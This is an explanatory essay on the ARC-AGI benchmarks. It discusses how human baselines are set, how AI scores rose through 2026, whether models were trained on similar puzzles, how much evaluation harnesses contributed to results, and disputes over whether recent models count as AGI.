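The incentives may have made the ARC-AGI-3 baseline easier to beat. Participants earned $5 for finishing a game, regardless of how many moves they took. People paid to save moves might well have used fewer.

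### Whether the median brings percentiles back

ARC-AGI-3 compares an AI with the median among people who completed the level. Because the median is the 50th percentile, this might seem to bring back the kind of ranking that Chollet's argument counts against. It also resembles Google DeepMind's scheme, which compares an AI with adults who already have the skill being tested.

ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a player spends finding out what a key does, so it ranks people by how efficiently they learn a game the first time they play it. This is much closer to what Chollet wants to measure than a chess ranking, which shows how well people play now, whether they have practiced for a month or for thirty years.

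Not all of those moves go into learning, though, because every level takes a certain number even for someone who already knows the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates this minimum and attributes the extra moves in the best first attempt to exploring. In a long level with simple rules, most of the moves might go into carrying out a plan, and the ranking would then be closer to a ranking of ordinary skill.

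The human level also depends on which people are chosen. Chollet's theory sets the required skill at the level of a human expert, while ARC Prize uses paid visitors to a testing center in San Francisco and leaves out those who didn't complete the level. Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, in 10, 12, 20, 25 and 40 moves. An AI that takes 20 moves scores 100 percent against the median finisher but only 36 percent against the second-best player. If the baseline were the upper median of all ten people, it would be someone who never completed the level, and any AI that completed it would beat the baseline.

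## What AI systems have scored and what the scores show

AI systems have caught up with people faster on each new version of ARC-AGI. The first version came out in 2019, and no AI matched people on it until late 2024. The third came out in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on it that September.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
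| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% or 87.5%, depending on computing power |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best models | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
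| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model |

### From 5 percent to nearly 100

Language models grew vastly larger between 2020 and 2024, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0 to 5 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had scored up to 50 percent years earlier. These results fit Chollet's argument that more training data can add skill without making a system better at learning new tasks.

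OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers, broke this pattern. A preview version scored 75.7 percent when it worked through each puzzle six times and 87.5 percent when it did so 1,024 times. ARC Prize puts the cost at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Earlier that year, Chollet had doubted that a large language model would reach 80 percent so soon, but he called o3 a genuine breakthrough. He thought older models retrieved a stored method that fit the question, while o3 seemed to search for a new combination of methods during the test. But he didn't consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

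Chollet also warned that ARC-AGI-2 might cut o3's score to under 30 percent. In May 2025, the best models scored about 3 percent, far below that. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 percent at $2.20 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 95.0 percent nine months later.

Systems that run without an internet connection have nearly caught up too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's competition entry scored 91.25 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in results ARC Prize released on December 4, 2026. The previous year's winning score was 24.03 percent. Chen's entry won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

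ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2 percent, in July, and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. Astra's result came less than six weeks after that.

### Fewer moves than people

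The simplest reading of Astra's score is that AI now learns tasks of this kind at least as efficiently as people do. In its best-scoring setup, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human finisher on 96 percent of levels, and an average of 51.7 percent fewer moves per level. ARC Prize's staff had expected that even an AI that could finish a game would need much more exploration than a person. Instead, they found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

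Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It used shorthand to record where the objects were, which controls moved them, and what it planned to do next. In one game, it wrote a one-line plan to extend one mechanism, retract another, and then shorten the first. It seems to have learned the rules of the game rather than pressing keys until something worked, which would have used up too many moves.

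People are still much cheaper. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or $171 per game even if it covered all 110 of ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games. Human testers received about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses, and ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of their brain power was worth less than a tenth of a cent. But Chollet's formula counts experience, not money or computing power, and Astra needed less experience with each game than the typical person who finished it.

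The formula also counts priors, and the comparison is much less reliable on these because the number of moves doesn't indicate how many similar games Astra had practiced during training.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Developers can train a model on puzzles that resemble a test without seeing the test itself, and some clearly have. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75 percent of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. The system that won the 2025 competition relied on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

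Evidence that commercial models have seen ARC data is usually indirect. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt presented the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's color code. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, but could not tell whether Google had exposed it to the data on purpose or how much the data had helped.

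Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers. ARC Prize (2026) says the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 "can't be memorized", but a developer could still build thousands of similar games and train a model on them, which would give it large priors.

Claude Opus 5 is the best-documented case of a model that may have been trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. It was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the benchmark's format became public. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on games of the same genre, according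 to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one bad game could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, even though its total was far lower. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader, though much smaller, gains on Witness. Opus 5 seems to have improved somewhat in general, with an extra boost on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody has published a similar comparison for Astra, whose score is much higher, so the size of any boost there is unknown.

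Practice on similar puzzles can't explain every result. CompressARC, a tiny program by Isaac Liao, starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, in about 20 minutes each. That score is low, but CompressARC achieved it without learning from earlier puzzles, so by Chollet's standard it may be more impressive than some much higher scores.

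### How much the harness contributed

To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it the test and determines what information it can keep from one step to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface.

OpenAI complained about this harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems:

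- After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time.
- Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

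Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he would rule out a harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but would allow general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He recognized that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one from the standard harness and one from a "provider adapter" that uses the company's own memory features.

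The two scores can differ widely. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter, which also cost less. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats this as the clearest sign that the software mattered more than the reasoning.

Constantin's title is overstated. With much the same memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent in OpenAI's July test, which used public games that are easier than the hidden ones. Most of the gap between 38.3 and 99.9 percent must therefore come from the newer model, Astra. But Constantin is right that the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent is misleading, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

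The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. Human testers remember what they were thinking one move ago, so erasing a model's reasoning after each move handicaps it in a way that no person experiences. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed in the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down. Newer models are getting closer to this. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard harness and 100 percent with the adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent in the standard harness.

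Even Astra's lower score, 62.7 percent in the standard harness, may be above the ordinary human level. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48 percent, since the baseline counts only people who finished.

A harness can also include its designers' ideas about how to solve the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99 percent on the public games. The harness first ran Opus 4.8 on every game, then ran Fable 5 on the games where Opus 4.8 scored below 80 and kept the better result. Human testers got one attempt at each game and were not told to think like a physicist. The 99 percent score is therefore partly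 due to the intelligence of the people who designed the method.

By September, a model could do much of this work itself. In another harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For the maze game TU93, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict how the patrols would move. ARC Prize keeps these results separate from the human comparison because the people it tested could not run code or use a scratch pad.

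### How far the ability extends

A system could learn these puzzles and games as quickly as people and still learn most other things slowly. In 2019, Chollet instead predicted that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of ordinary human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He reasoned that people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well on mental tasks in general, and that a solver with human-like priors would be useful for human-like problems. He called the prediction speculative and said it could fail if ARC had shortcuts that didn't require intelligence.

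The early results went against the prediction. Chollet said the o3 preview was "arguably approaching human-level performance" on ARC-AGI-1, but a few months later the best models could solve almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which have the same format and need no extra knowledge. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 didn't guarantee high scores on the games either. GPT-5.6 solved 92.5 percent of the puzzles but scored 7.8 percent on the games, and the standard harness explains only part of the difference. In November 2026 a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on the puzzles and 2.55 percent on the games. A person who could solve that many of the puzzles would presumably do better on the games.

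In their 2025 paper on o3, Pfister and Jud argued that a system can solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying enormous numbers of combinations of known operations, and that o3's high score came from doing this with a lot of computing power. Most real problems don't allow this, since people usually can't test thousands of solutions before choosing one. The objection is much weaker against ARC-AGI-3, where every trial in the game uses up a move. A model can still simulate plans without making moves, but only after it has learned enough of the rules to predict what will happen.

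ARC Prize gave a different explanation in December 2025, saying that AI could reliably automate a task if the model had enough knowledge of the subject and could check its answers. It argued that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way, and that this is why AI can be brilliant in one field and weak in another. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also holds that AI doesn't think or reason as humans do, and she discusses better ways to measure it in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). An ARC score records whether the final grid is right or how many moves a game took. A model could reach the same result as a person by a very different method, and the difference might show only on another kind of task.

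The latest systems make Chollet's prediction look better. The generation of models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 has also produced major mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organizers think such work, like the games, draws on the ability to set goals, plan, remember and explore. This is plausible, but companies also train their models heavily on mathematics, so success in the games and success in mathematics could have separate causes. Chollet's prediction was also about teaching a machine new tasks with a few examples, which a proof in a subject the model has studied at length doesn't test.

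### AGI claims and the next version

OpenAI's Greg Brockman ended his remarks at Astra's launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads this as a claim about history rather than a measurement, because Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the beginning. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI". He sees a major advance in rapid learning and computer use, but no proof yet of human-level ability across real life or of open-ended invention.

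In a post that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI. A skeptic could say that ARC Prize will never call any model AGI. On this view, each time AI masters a version of the test, ARC Prize releases another that AI fails, because its staff choose tasks that are hard for current systems.

ARC Prize replies that its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and that a good test has to change as the gap shrinks. The dates support this defense, since Chollet had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022 and ARC Prize had started on the third version by the time it announced the o3 result. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet did give an end point in December 2024, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary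 people but hard for AI.

This standard is difficult to apply, because failing to find such a task might only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. But it does allow the gap to close, and AI has taken less time to master each version than the one before.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. After Astra's result, ARC Prize also said it was looking at how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds better AI. Ordinary people invent things, such as a new game or a way to fix a broken chair, but very few can improve an AI system. If ARC-AGI-4 asks for things that most people can't do, a low score on it won't show that AI is below the ordinary human level.
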